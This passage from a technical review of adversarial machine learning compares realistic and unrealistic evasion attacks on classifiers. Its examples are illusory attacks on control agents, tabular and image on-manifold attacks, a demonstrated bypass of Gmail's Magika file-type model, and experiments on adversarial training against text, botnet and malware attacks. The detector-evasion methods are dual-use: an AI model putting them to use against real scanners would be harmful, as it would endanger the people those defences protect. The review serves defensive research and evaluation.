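| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

The illusory attack did nearly as much damage as SA-MDP on CartPole and 66–71% as much on the other tasks. Its detection rate stayed close to or below the false-alarm rate.

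The definition's guarantee does not cover these results. The KL divergence is hard to estimate for long sequences, so the training method instead penalised the squared difference between each false observation and the one the system's dynamics predicted. The team also adjusted the limit to the detector's sensitivity on each task. Like SIA's results, the low detection rates therefore apply only to the detector tested.

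The perfect attack does keep the guarantee, but the attacker needs more control. It replaces the starting observation with its mirror image, simulates a believable sequence from there, and shows the victim this sequence instead of the real readings. This works only if the mirrored starting state is as likely as the real one and the attacker knows the dynamics. The damage also varies, and on Hopper the attack lowered the reward only from 958 to 679.

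Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of the two balancing tasks to 10 people. The participants called 34% of the clean videos suspicious, compared with 32% of those showing illusory attacks and 81% of those showing SA-MDP attacks. The contrast with SA-MDP is large, but a modest difference between illusory and clean videos could easily go unnoticed with only 10 participants.

### In-distribution success rates for tables

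*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each record into a short code and reconstructs the record from it. The attack looks for a small change to the 8 or 16 numbers in the code that makes the classifier mislabel the reconstructed record.

They measure how far a code $z$ lies from the training codes with the Mahalanobis distance,

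$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training codes. A record is an outlier if its distance exceeds a threshold. The in-distribution success rate combines the attack success rate with the outlier rate:

$$\text{in-distribution success} = \text{attack success} \times (1 - \text{outlier rate})$$

The results against a standard neural network were as follows, in percent:

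| Data | PGD success | PGD outliers | PGD in-distribution | Code attack success | Code attack outliers | Code attack in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| Phishing | 96.8 | 100 | 0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| German (credit) | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Electricity | 62.6 | 0 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
| Pen digits | 85.4 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
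| Covertype (forests) | 95.0 | 100 | 0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |

PGD's outlier rate ranged from 0% to 100%, so a successful attack on tabular data may or may not produce unusual records. PGD had a large budget of 0.5, which He and colleagues describe as half of each feature's range, and a smaller budget might have produced fewer outliers. The code attack had a higher in-distribution rate than PGD on five of the six data sets. It did badly on the German credit data, where 1,000 records were too few to train a good autoencoder and the reconstruction got only about 74% of the categories right.

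The formula only estimates the share of records that both fool the model and stay in distribution. Suppose 60 of 100 altered records fool the model and 40 are outliers. The formula gives 36%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 20%, if every outlier fools the model, to 60%, if none does. This uncertainty does not change the ranking on the income data, where PGD's true rate lies between 17.6% and 21.8% and the code attack's lies between 34.5% and 51.0%.

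The outlier rates are less certain. The published formula compares the distance $D$ with a threshold meant for $D^2$. For a code with 16 numbers, the usual 95% threshold is 26.3 for $D^2$, or about 5.1 for $D$. If the experiments used the formula as printed, only records with $D$ above 26.3 counted as outliers, and the true outlier rates would be higher. The comparison also favours the code attack, because it uses the same autoencoder as the attack, and the attack is designed to keep its changes to the code small.

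He and colleagues describe records that pass their check as statistically indistinguishable from the input data, but the check tests each record separately. A batch of 50 identical, typical records would contain no outliers, yet a two-sample test would easily distinguish it from real data. The check also does not cover domain constraints.

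## Whether a realistic attack must look like clean data

Matching clean-data statistics makes an attack harder or less damaging, and researchers disagree about whether real attackers have to accept these costs.

### What a difference in distribution implies

Grosse and colleagues claim that adversarial examples differ from legitimate data by definition, because a classifier would correctly label any inputs that followed the distribution it had learned. This argument assumes that an input determines its correct label. If identical inputs can have different correct labels, an attack can match clean data exactly. For instance, a malicious app and a harmless one might have the same DREBIN features, and no test on those features could tell them apart. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes a similar outcome for deepfakes. With enough data and computing power, fake images should eventually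 follow the same distribution as real ones, and a detector could then only guess.

Even when the distributions of attack inputs and clean data differ, the difference may be impossible to measure from a few samples, and each input may be ordinary. Suppose the clean data consist of a trillion equally likely records, and a classifier misclassifies a random 1% of them. An attacker who sends only the misclassified records never sends the other 99%, so the two distributions are very different, even though every record sent is an ordinary clean record.

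A test that doesn't know which records the classifier gets wrong can only look for repeats, which are more common in the attacker's data because the attacker draws from ten billion records instead of a trillion. The test would need about 118,000 of the attacker's records for an even chance of seeing a repeat. Real attacks usually leave more of a pattern than this, so some tests can detect them with 50 inputs. But that depends on the particular attack and does not follow from the definition. Grosse and colleagues treat the small sample size as a hypothesis to test.

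In practice, an attacker can submit ordinary, unmodified inputs in the hope that the model gets one wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this a "test set attack" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

### Detectors and human viewers

Kaya and colleagues argue from practice in computer security that a realistic attacker must avoid detection. Many organisations run intrusion detection systems, which learn patterns of normal activity and raise an alarm when activity departs from them. An intruder has to do the intended damage without setting off the alarm. Kaya and colleagues cite attacks from 2002 and 2006 that imitated normal system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system) and normal network traffic.

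This is a good reason to test attacks against the detectors that defenders use, but it doesn't show that an attack must match clean data in every respect. If a monitoring system records only the average packet size and the number of connections per hour, an intruder needs to keep only those two figures normal.

Gilmer and colleagues start from the attacker's options. They sort attacks into five categories by what the attacker may submit, and look for a real product or service that fits each one:

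| Category | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
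| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the attacker's content or does its job | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The boxing example shows why a visible change may not matter. The pirate needs to fool an automated copyright filter, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a film of someone's television. Phishing victims don't want the attack to succeed, but they can also overlook large changes to a company's logo if it keeps its original meaning. Hao, Diwan and colleagues start from this observation in their work on a set of attacks called LogoMorph.

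Gilmer and colleagues found no case where the attack had to be indistinguishable from the original, though they accept that an attacker may be able to deny a less noticeable attack or use it for longer. They also looked at cases that other researchers had used to justify small perturbations. One was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars, but an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Their conclusion depends on how thoroughly they searched, since a single convincing example would overturn it, and they describe their own scenarios as sketches.

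Defences built for small changes can fail badly when the attacker makes larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which had resisted many attacks using ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels, so that people could still read the digit, the model got every image wrong. Another attack drew a line at a random angle across the digit. It needed no access to the model's weights or training data, and typically found a mistake within six queries.

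Gilmer et al. and Kaya et al. disagree less than they seem to, because Gilmer et al. mostly consider whether a person would notice a change, while Kaya et al. consider whether a program would detect a departure from normal activity. Some detectors easily catch PGD images that look normal to people, and malware that no person ever looks at can still trigger a statistical detector.

The order of moves also affects whether statistical detection works. If attackers must choose a method before the defender builds a detector, the defender can collect examples and learn their pattern, but there is no fixed pattern to learn when the attack adapts to the defender's model. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that confusion over this point contributed to the cycle of researchers proposing detectors and Carlini and Wagner breaking them. A detector that fails against an adaptive attacker may still be useful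 against a spammer who keeps sending the same kind of message.

### Choosing an input and repeating it

Standard measures of robust accuracy start from randomly chosen clean inputs and count how many the attacker can turn into mistakes. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker may be able to choose the starting point and, after finding one mistake, use it again. If a model gets a share $r$ of clean inputs wrong, the attacker needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake. Over $m$ inputs, the error rate becomes roughly

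$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a model misclassifies 2% of CIFAR-10 images, the attacker would need about 50 tries to find an input it gets wrong. Repeating that input for the rest of 10,000 inputs would give an error rate of about 99.5%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the model's ordinary error rate would have to be about 0.01%.

Adversarial training doesn't prevent this attack and can make it easier by raising the error rate on clean data. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network, for example, misclassified 12.9% of clean images, so an attacker would need only about eight tries on average.

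Each copy in this attack is an ordinary clean image, but a batch of identical images is extremely unusual. A defender could catch the attack by looking for duplicates, without using MMD. The attacker could respond by collecting several mistakes and alternating between them, or by using the same mistake against different victims who don't compare records. Goodfellow recommends research on models that keep changing after deployment, so that a mistake that works once may not work again, but he does not present this as a tested defence.

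### Adversarial examples within the data distribution

The test set attack relies on luck to find a clean input that the model gets wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, study attacks that search for such inputs. They assume that realistic images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Most random combinations of pixels lie off this surface. Moving along it might change a letter's slant or thickness.

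An on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ stays on this surface and fools the classifier, but its original class $y$ is still the most probable one under the true data distribution:

$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every } y' \ne y$$

This condition rules out a handwritten 5 that the attack has turned into a real 6, since the classifier would be right to call it a 6.

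To find these examples, Stutz and colleagues convert an image into a short code $z$ and look for a small change $\zeta$ to the code, much as He and colleagues later did for tables:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The decoder, dec, turns the altered code back into an image. Each class has its own decoder, which helps keep the original label correct. Typical results were a handwritten 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar, whereas ordinary attacks added what looked like random noise.

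The clearest evidence comes from an artificial data set of letters in 1,000 fonts. Stutz and colleagues generated the images by shifting, rotating and stretching the letters, so they knew the true manifold. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the point on it nearest to each example was nearly always the original image.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. More training data reduced the ordinary test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. It barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks, except on adversarially trained networks. The team concludes that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new clean inputs correctly.

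Test error and vulnerability to on-manifold attacks are closely related but not the same. Test error measures how often a model misclassifies a random clean input, while an attack searches the area around each input for a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier result on artificial high-dimensional data, where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model got fewer than 1 in 100 million clean inputs wrong. Better generalisation helps, but a very low test error may not be enough. The evidence from real images is also weaker. The relationship was less clear on Fashion-MNIST, and on photographs of faces most of the supposedly on-manifold examples did not look very realistic, because the decoders only approximated the true manifold.

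If only in-distribution attacks counted, defenders would have little reason to train against small pixel changes. They could concentrate on accuracy and avoid some drawbacks of such training. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, adversarially trained networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

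Requiring a realistic attack to look like clean data would exclude attacks that work. An ordinary classifier accepts any valid image, including one far from the data manifold, so a network could resist every on-manifold attack and still fail against PGD. Excluding off-manifold attacks makes sense only if the system reliably rejects inputs outside the distribution, and detectors have not been reliable enough against adaptive attackers to justify this.

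### The file classifier used by Gmail

A test on a deployed system shows how little an attack may need to resemble clean data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to send each attachment to the malware scanner for its file type, such as PDF or Windows program. An attacker who fooled Magika could get a malicious PDF sent to the wrong scanner, without having to fool the PDF scanner.

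Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail used the same weights, so the team could compute gradients for the deployed model. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken in equal parts from the beginning, middle and end. When the team ignored the rules of each file format, changing five of these bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files.

The team then restricted the changes to parts of a file that don't affect how it works, such as comments in a PDF or names inside a ZIP archive. They tested seven common formats, and changing 13 bytes was enough for 90% of attacks to succeed. With no limit on the number of bytes, every attack succeeded.

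Nasr and colleagues say that malware authors have no particular reason to keep the number of changed bytes small. A person must still be able to recognise an altered photograph, but malware only has to run, and changing 100 bytes in a hidden comment is no more obvious than changing 10. They report the number of bytes to compare defences and show how easily the model fails.

To test the whole system, the researchers altered a malicious PDF and emailed it to an account they controlled. Gmail delivered it, and the file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Besides fooling Magika, they had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, disguise it from simpler file-type checks, and remove the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The missing ending might make some recipients suspicious or stop the file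 from opening on their computers.

The attack therefore had to pass several specific checks, and the team did not try to match the statistics of ordinary attachments. This was one demonstration, done with Gmail's permission, so it does not show how often such an attack would reach real users.

The team also tried several defences, including adversarial training, which protected the model against attacks that changed up to about as many bytes as the training attacks did. Nearly every attack that changed more bytes succeeded. Training against 10-byte changes cut accuracy on clean files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes cut it to below 90%.

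A more successful defence scrambled the input with a secret key before it reached the model. It used one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses many more. More scrambling would have made the files too hard for the model to classify. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since deployed this defence in Gmail.

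That result applies to an attacker who doesn't have the key and prepares the attack on other models. A real attacker also isn't limited to 50 bytes, because many common formats leave more than 1,000 bytes free near the start of the file. Nasr and colleagues found that changing enough bytes could still fool the defended model, even when the changes were random. The defence makes an attack harder, which was their stated aim, but doesn't rule it out.

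### What is known about real attackers

Outside such tests, there is little evidence that criminals use gradient-based attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, compares research on adversarial machine learning with practice. In slides about this work, Apruzzese (2023) reports that a search of the AI Incident Database found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

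Later papers cite this finding, including *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). The 2026 paper adds that outsiders can't normally obtain an intrusion detector's gradients or send it queries, and argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. These citations show that researchers still find the claim plausible, but they don't come from new searches for incidents.

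The lack of reported cases is also fairly weak evidence. An attack that nobody notices won't appear in a database, and a defender who finds an altered file may be unable to tell how the attacker chose the changes. Gmail's use of public weights shows that attackers can sometimes get the access they need.

Attackers do try to evade machine-learning systems by other means. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues refer to analyses of adversarial phishing pages found in the real world. Apruzzese also describes data from a security company whose phishing detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. This uncertainty means that many inputs were near the detector's decision boundary, but it doesn't prove that anyone designed them to fool the detector.

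### When an attacker has to match clean data

The need to match clean data depends largely on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding unnoticed and a chance $q$ of getting the attacker caught. Otherwise, the attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

Goodfellow gives two examples that differ in this way. In one, an attacker wears specially patterned glasses to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance, and a failed attempt may lead to arrest. With $p$ at 2% and $q$ at 50%, the attacker has a 3.8% chance of getting in. A less suspicious disguise that cuts $q$ to 5% would raise this to 16.7%, even if it also halved $p$ to 1%. It therefore makes sense for this attacker to accept a weaker attack to avoid notice.

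In the other example, someone uploads fake images from anonymous accounts until one gets past a deepfake detector. Being flagged does the attacker almost no harm, so $q$ is close to zero and the attacker will eventually succeed. Halving $p$ to make the images look more normal would only double the average number of attempts from 50 to 100. An attacker at the guarded entrance could also make many attempts safely by buying a copy of the face recognition system and testing glasses at home.

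The value of $q$ also depends on who reviews the alarms. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, and a defender who ignores them hardly deters anyone. A careful human reviewer can make even a successful attack useless. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a licence plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it. If the misreading sends the photograph to a person who can read the plate, the attacker gains nothing. The attacker has to hide the plate from people as well, and matching the statistics of ordinary plates would not help with that.

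Batch tests rarely affect an attacker with a single file to deliver, but an intruder who stays on a monitored network for months can't ignore them, because each day's traffic gives the defender more data to test. That intruder needs to match normal traffic, but only in the statistics that the monitoring system measures.

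## Whether training on unrealistic examples stops realistic attacks

A defender can train on PGD's altered features even if they don't correspond to any real file or network record, because adversarial training is meant to protect against a whole set of changes. If that set includes every realistic attack, the impossible examples in it don't weaken the guarantee.

### The set argument

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be the altered inputs that training covers and $\mathcal{R}(x)$ the altered inputs that a real attacker could produce. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ lies entirely inside $\mathcal{S}(x)$, then

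$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{R}(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

The worst realistic input can't have a higher loss than the worst input in the larger set, so Mądry and colleagues' guarantee for the larger set also covers realistic attacks.

The average worst-case loss limits how often an attack can succeed. Classifiers usually train on the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that picks a wrong label gives the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{S}$ averages 0.069, an attacker using examples from $\mathcal{S}$, realistic or not, can fool the model on at most 10% of inputs.

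Robust accuracy over $\mathcal{S}$ is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy against realistic attacks. If a model withstands every change in $\mathcal{S}$ on 70% of inputs, it withstands the realistic ones on at least 70%. A published robust accuracy is a less reliable lower bound, because it is measured with particular attacks that may have missed some changes that fool the model.

### Where the argument breaks down

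Realistic changes may be larger than those covered in training. Suppose a malware detector scales file size so that 0 means an empty file and 1 means 10 megabytes, and its training covers changes of up to 0.1 per feature. An attacker who appends 3 megabytes of unused data changes this feature by 0.3, and the file still runs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that attackers can bloat a file, for example with useless sections, to modify almost any feature that a detector reads from the program's code. Pierazzi and colleagues warn that limits on the size of a change in feature space are often a poor guide to the risk of a real attack.

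The defender can't always solve this by raising the budget. If the budget is larger than the distance from a malicious file to the nearest harmless one, the allowed set contains that harmless file. Training would then require the model to classify the same features as both malicious and harmless, and no model can have a low loss on both.

Training may also fail to reach a low loss on the set it covers. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' strongest attacks still fooled their trained model on more than half of the images. The guarantee doesn't show whether any of those attacks are realistic. Most training methods only estimate the worst case by searching for it with an attack, and a weak attack can miss it, as SLIDE did in Croce and Hein's experiment.

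Finally, protecting a model against impossible inputs can make it worse on ordinary ones. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, measured this effect on Android apps, using the F1 score and a compact set of features called RAMDA. A linear support vector machine scored 71.3% without adversarial training, 51.8% after training on PGD examples and 70.9% after training on realistic ones. They suggest that impossible examples blur the border between the classes and force the model to fit regions that no app can reach. A linear model is affected most because it has only one flat boundary to move. Their deep network's score fell only slightly, from 82.8% without adversarial training to 81.5% with PGD.

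Training on unrealistic examples may still stop realistic attacks. A model may resist changes that its training never covered, so the training can work better than the set argument implies. Finding out requires an experiment with realistic attacks.

### Three domains and their attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran that experiment in a study first posted in 2022. They needed domains with rules that inputs must obey, public data, and a realistic attack with working public code. Few domains qualified, and they chose three:

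| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DistilBERT, a small language model | Neural network | Random forest |
| Unrealistic attacks for training | DeepWordBug | PGD | PGD and two versions of MoEvA2 |
| Realistic attacks to stop | TextFooler and PWWS | FENCE | AIMED |
| Training method | One pass through clean texts, then four through adversarial ones | Adversarial training for ten passes | Retraining with adversarial examples from 1,500 files |

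In each domain, the team trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then compared both with an ordinary model under a realistic attack.

The text attacks all first find the words that most influence the model. DeepWordBug changes characters in those words, and might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces the words with others of similar meaning, which gives "faintly executed comedy". PWWS also swaps synonyms, but uses the model's probabilities to decide which words to replace and in what order.

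For botnets, FENCE enforces the rules that link features, while PGD does not. The malware experiment used MoEvA2's genetic search both with its rules and without them (U-MoEvA2).

AIMED edits real Windows programs. It makes variants of a malicious file, each with about ten changes, and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can do no damage. If a variant still works, AIMED extracts its features and checks whether the classifier accepts it as harmless. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the better variants, favouring those that work, fool the classifier and stay similar to the original.

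These checks explain why the realistic attacks took up to 22,650 times as long per example. Changing a letter takes almost no work, whereas TextFooler has to find a synonym and check that the sentence keeps its meaning and grammar. FENCE has to recalculate related features and search for a change that fits the budget. Unlike these two, AIMED has to execute each candidate program. At 45 seconds per file, 1,500 AIMED examples take almost 19 hours, compared with three seconds for PGD. The actual time may be longer, because *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024), a thesis that includes the same study, gives an average of one to two minutes per file.

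Someone also has to build or adapt the attack and set up the sandbox. In slides from 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate that training on realistic examples takes from 3 to more than 1,000 times as many resources as ordinary training.

### Misspellings and synonyms

The text experiment used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, tweets labelled as offensive or not, and news stories from AG News sorted by topic. The table gives accuracy in percent:

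| Data | Training | Clean texts | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary | 83.68 | 5.49 | 12.22 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 83.40 | 9.34 | 19.57 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 80.49 | 17.72 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary | 81.04 | 11.56 | 18.45 |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.11 | 19.20 | 28.01 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.47 | 43.21 | 44.95 |
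| AG News | Ordinary | 89.60 | 16.07 | 32.37 |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 89.80 | 17.29 | 39.87 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 89.90 | 26.14 | 45.72 |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on synonyms. Against TextFooler, it gave 12% to 31% of the improvement that TextFooler training gave. The smallest gain, on AG News, was 1.22 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 stories, which could easily be due to chance.

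PWWS gives a fairer comparison because neither model had trained on it. Against it, training on misspellings achieved 36–56% of the improvement. Dyrmishi and colleagues take the success of TextFooler training against PWWS as a sign that protection from one realistic attack extends to others. But PWWS, like TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, so the result may not extend to attacks that rearrange or add sentences.

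Even the better training left the models vulnerable to attack. After training on TextFooler's examples, the film-review model was still wrong on more than 80% of the reviews that TextFooler had attacked. The study describes the loss of accuracy on clean text as negligible, but accuracy fell by about four points on the tweets after DeepWordBug training and by about three on the reviews after TextFooler training.

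The team continued the DeepWordBug training for up to 20 passes instead of five, creating one new misspelled example per text on each adversarial pass. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level of the short TextFooler training on any of the three data sets.

To check which attack was realistic, the team corrected the spelling of successful adversarial texts with LanguageTools, a proofreading service. This filtered out 87.4% of the examples from DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and 7.31% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. A defender who already runs a spell checker would therefore gain little from training against misspellings, but would still need protection against synonyms.

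The spelling check tests only whether a particular filter removes an example. An attacker could still post a review containing "pKorly", and readers would understand it. In that sense, DeepWordBug's examples are as realistic as the doctored Cylance files, which also looked odd. Conversely, "faintly executed comedy" passes a spelling check but is hardly natural English. Dyrmishi's thesis also reports a survey of 378 people and concludes that existing text attacks are impractical where people read the text. The text experiment is therefore better evidence about transfer between kinds of edit, where training against one protects only partly against another, than about impossible inputs.

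### Botnet records that break every rule

The botnet experiment gave the opposite result. It used recordings of three botnets from CTU-13, called Neris, Rbot and Virut. None of PGD's altered records obeyed the rules that link the features, while all of FENCE's did. The ROC AUC in the table measures how well the model ranks clean botnet records above harmless ones:

| Botnet | Training | ROC AUC on clean data | Robust accuracy under FENCE |
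|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.54% | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30% | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61% | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52% | 84.85% |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52% | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64% | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 79.96% | 70.84% |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75% | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91% | 100% |

PGD training stopped every FENCE attack and reduced performance on clean data less than FENCE training did. Bostani and colleagues found the reverse with their linear model. One possible reason is that this version of PGD stopped changing each example as soon as it fooled the network, which keeps the changes small and is known to preserve clean accuracy.

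The set argument fits this experiment fairly well. Both attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 12 in training, so the records FENCE could produce within that budget were a small part of the set PGD could search. But the argument doesn't guarantee the result, because an attack that stops at the first success doesn't search for the worst case.

Most of the evidence comes from Neris. The ordinary Rbot model was not much better than guessing on clean data, so a defender would probably not deploy it, and the Virut model was mediocre. Both also resisted most FENCE attacks before any adversarial training, which left less room for improvement.

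A robust accuracy of 100% can also be misleading when the attack starts only from botnet records, because a model that labelled all traffic as botnet traffic would achieve it too. The ROC AUC doesn't rule this out, because it depends on how the model ranks records, not on the threshold it uses. The false-alarm rate at that threshold would show whether the model does this, but the study doesn't report it.

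The perfect scores also come from tests against a single gradient attack. MoEvA2's genetic search had succeeded on other CTU-13 models where a constrained gradient attack failed, so running it against the PGD-trained networks would be a useful check.

### Malware that still runs

For malware, cheap examples did almost nothing. The random forest received 24,222 features per file, and all but 141 of them were open to change. The team counted how often each attack's examples obeyed a list of rules for Windows program files, then measured accuracy on clean files and on malware altered by AIMED:

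| Training examples | Obeyed the listed rules | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| U-MoEvA2 | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, or about six of the 1,069 files the team used to test the ordinary model. AIMED training raised it by 18.99 points.

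The two versions of MoEvA2 allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the search had to satisfy the listed rules. This requirement made almost no difference, so satisfying the rules does not by itself explain why the AIMED examples were useful.

The team then increased the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, again with no visible effect. The thesis concludes that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will. The 2023 slides say "probably never", which fits the evidence better, since the team tested only a fourfold increase. Bostani and colleagues dispute the claim because they found that larger numbers of unrealistic examples can help Android detectors.

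### Direction, size and features changed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three results by how closely the unrealistic changes resemble the realistic ones. They compare direction with the cosine similarity. If $u$ is the unrealistic change to an input and $r$ the realistic change to the same input, then

$$\cos(u, r) = \frac{u \cdot r}{\|u\|_2\,\|r\|_2}$$

A value of 1 means that both changes point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For size, the team defines "aggressiveness" as

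$$\frac{\|x' - x\|_2}{\|x_{\text{near}} - x\|_2}$$

where $x_{\text{near}}$ is the nearest original example that truly belongs to the attack's target class and that the model classifies correctly. For malware, it is the nearest harmless file that the model recognises as harmless. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input half that distance.

The slides average both measures for each domain. The last row of the table is calculated from the accuracy results, and shows how much of the benefit of realistic training the unrealistic examples achieved:

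| | Text | Botnets | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Size of realistic changes relative to unrealistic ones | 1.04 | 3.24 | 2,817 |
| Share of the benefit | 12–56% | 100% | 3% at most |

In the botnet attacks, PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD changed every feature it could, but most of them only slightly.

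An attack that changes hundreds of features can therefore move the input in nearly the same direction as one that changes a single feature. Suppose FENCE changes only the byte count, while PGD changes the byte count by 4 units and 431 other features by 0.1 each. The length of PGD's change is $\sqrt{16 + 4.31} \approx 4.51$, so the cosine similarity is 4/4.51, or about 0.89. The measured average similarities were 0.88 for Neris, 0.90 for Virut and 0.97 for Rbot.

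In the malware experiment, the attacks changed different features. PGD altered nearly all of them, while both versions of MoEvA2 mainly altered the counts of each byte value in the file. AIMED altered these counts and many features that record which functions a program imports. AIMED changed 266 features in every example.

The malware result fits this account, but the difference between text and botnets does not. The changes made by the realistic and unrealistic attacks were about equally similar in direction for text and botnets, and they were closer in size for text. By these two measures, training on misspellings should have protected against synonym attacks at least as well as training on PGD examples protected against FENCE.

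One reason may be that the text figures are not comparable with the others. Words have no natural numerical features, so the team measured changes in the model's last hidden layer. At that layer, any successful attack has to move the text towards the other class. Two very different edits may therefore seem to move the text in the same direction.

For text, the team also suggests that DeepWordBug's examples cover less of the space around the decision boundary. They sum the distances from each attack's examples to their common centre. The sum was 71.7% higher for TextFooler on positive film reviews, but only 6% higher on inoffensive tweets. Because the score is a sum rather than an average, it would also rise if TextFooler produced more successful examples. The explanation is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it.

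### Size and realism changed together

The malware experiment can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of how much each file was changed. On average, the three unrealistic attacks moved a file only 1–2% of the way to the nearest recognised harmless file. These examples are almost copies of the originals, so retraining on them with the label "malware" gives the forest little new information. There is little reason to expect 6,000 near-copies to help much more than 1,500. Unrealistic examples with changes as large as AIMED's might have worked better.

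The average size of AIMED's changes was 42.26, over 2,000 times the figure for PGD. But very few files may account for most of this average. The thesis gives a standard deviation of 629.34, and both figures would arise if 1 example in 223 had a value near 9,400 and the rest were close to zero. Values that high are possible when a malicious file has almost the same features as a harmless one, because the measure then divides by a tiny distance. The paper's table lists the 629.34 beside MoEvA2 instead of AIMED. That must be a mistake, because MoEvA2's sizes are never negative and average about 0.02, so their standard deviation across 1,500 examples could be at most about 1.

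A median would show how large a typical AIMED change was. PGD's largest ℓ2 change was much smaller than AIMED's, which is further evidence of a difference in size, although it also depends on extreme cases. PGD's largest change stopped growing once the budget passed 0.1. Both results would be expected if PGD stopped as soon as it had fooled its target, as it did in the botnet experiment.

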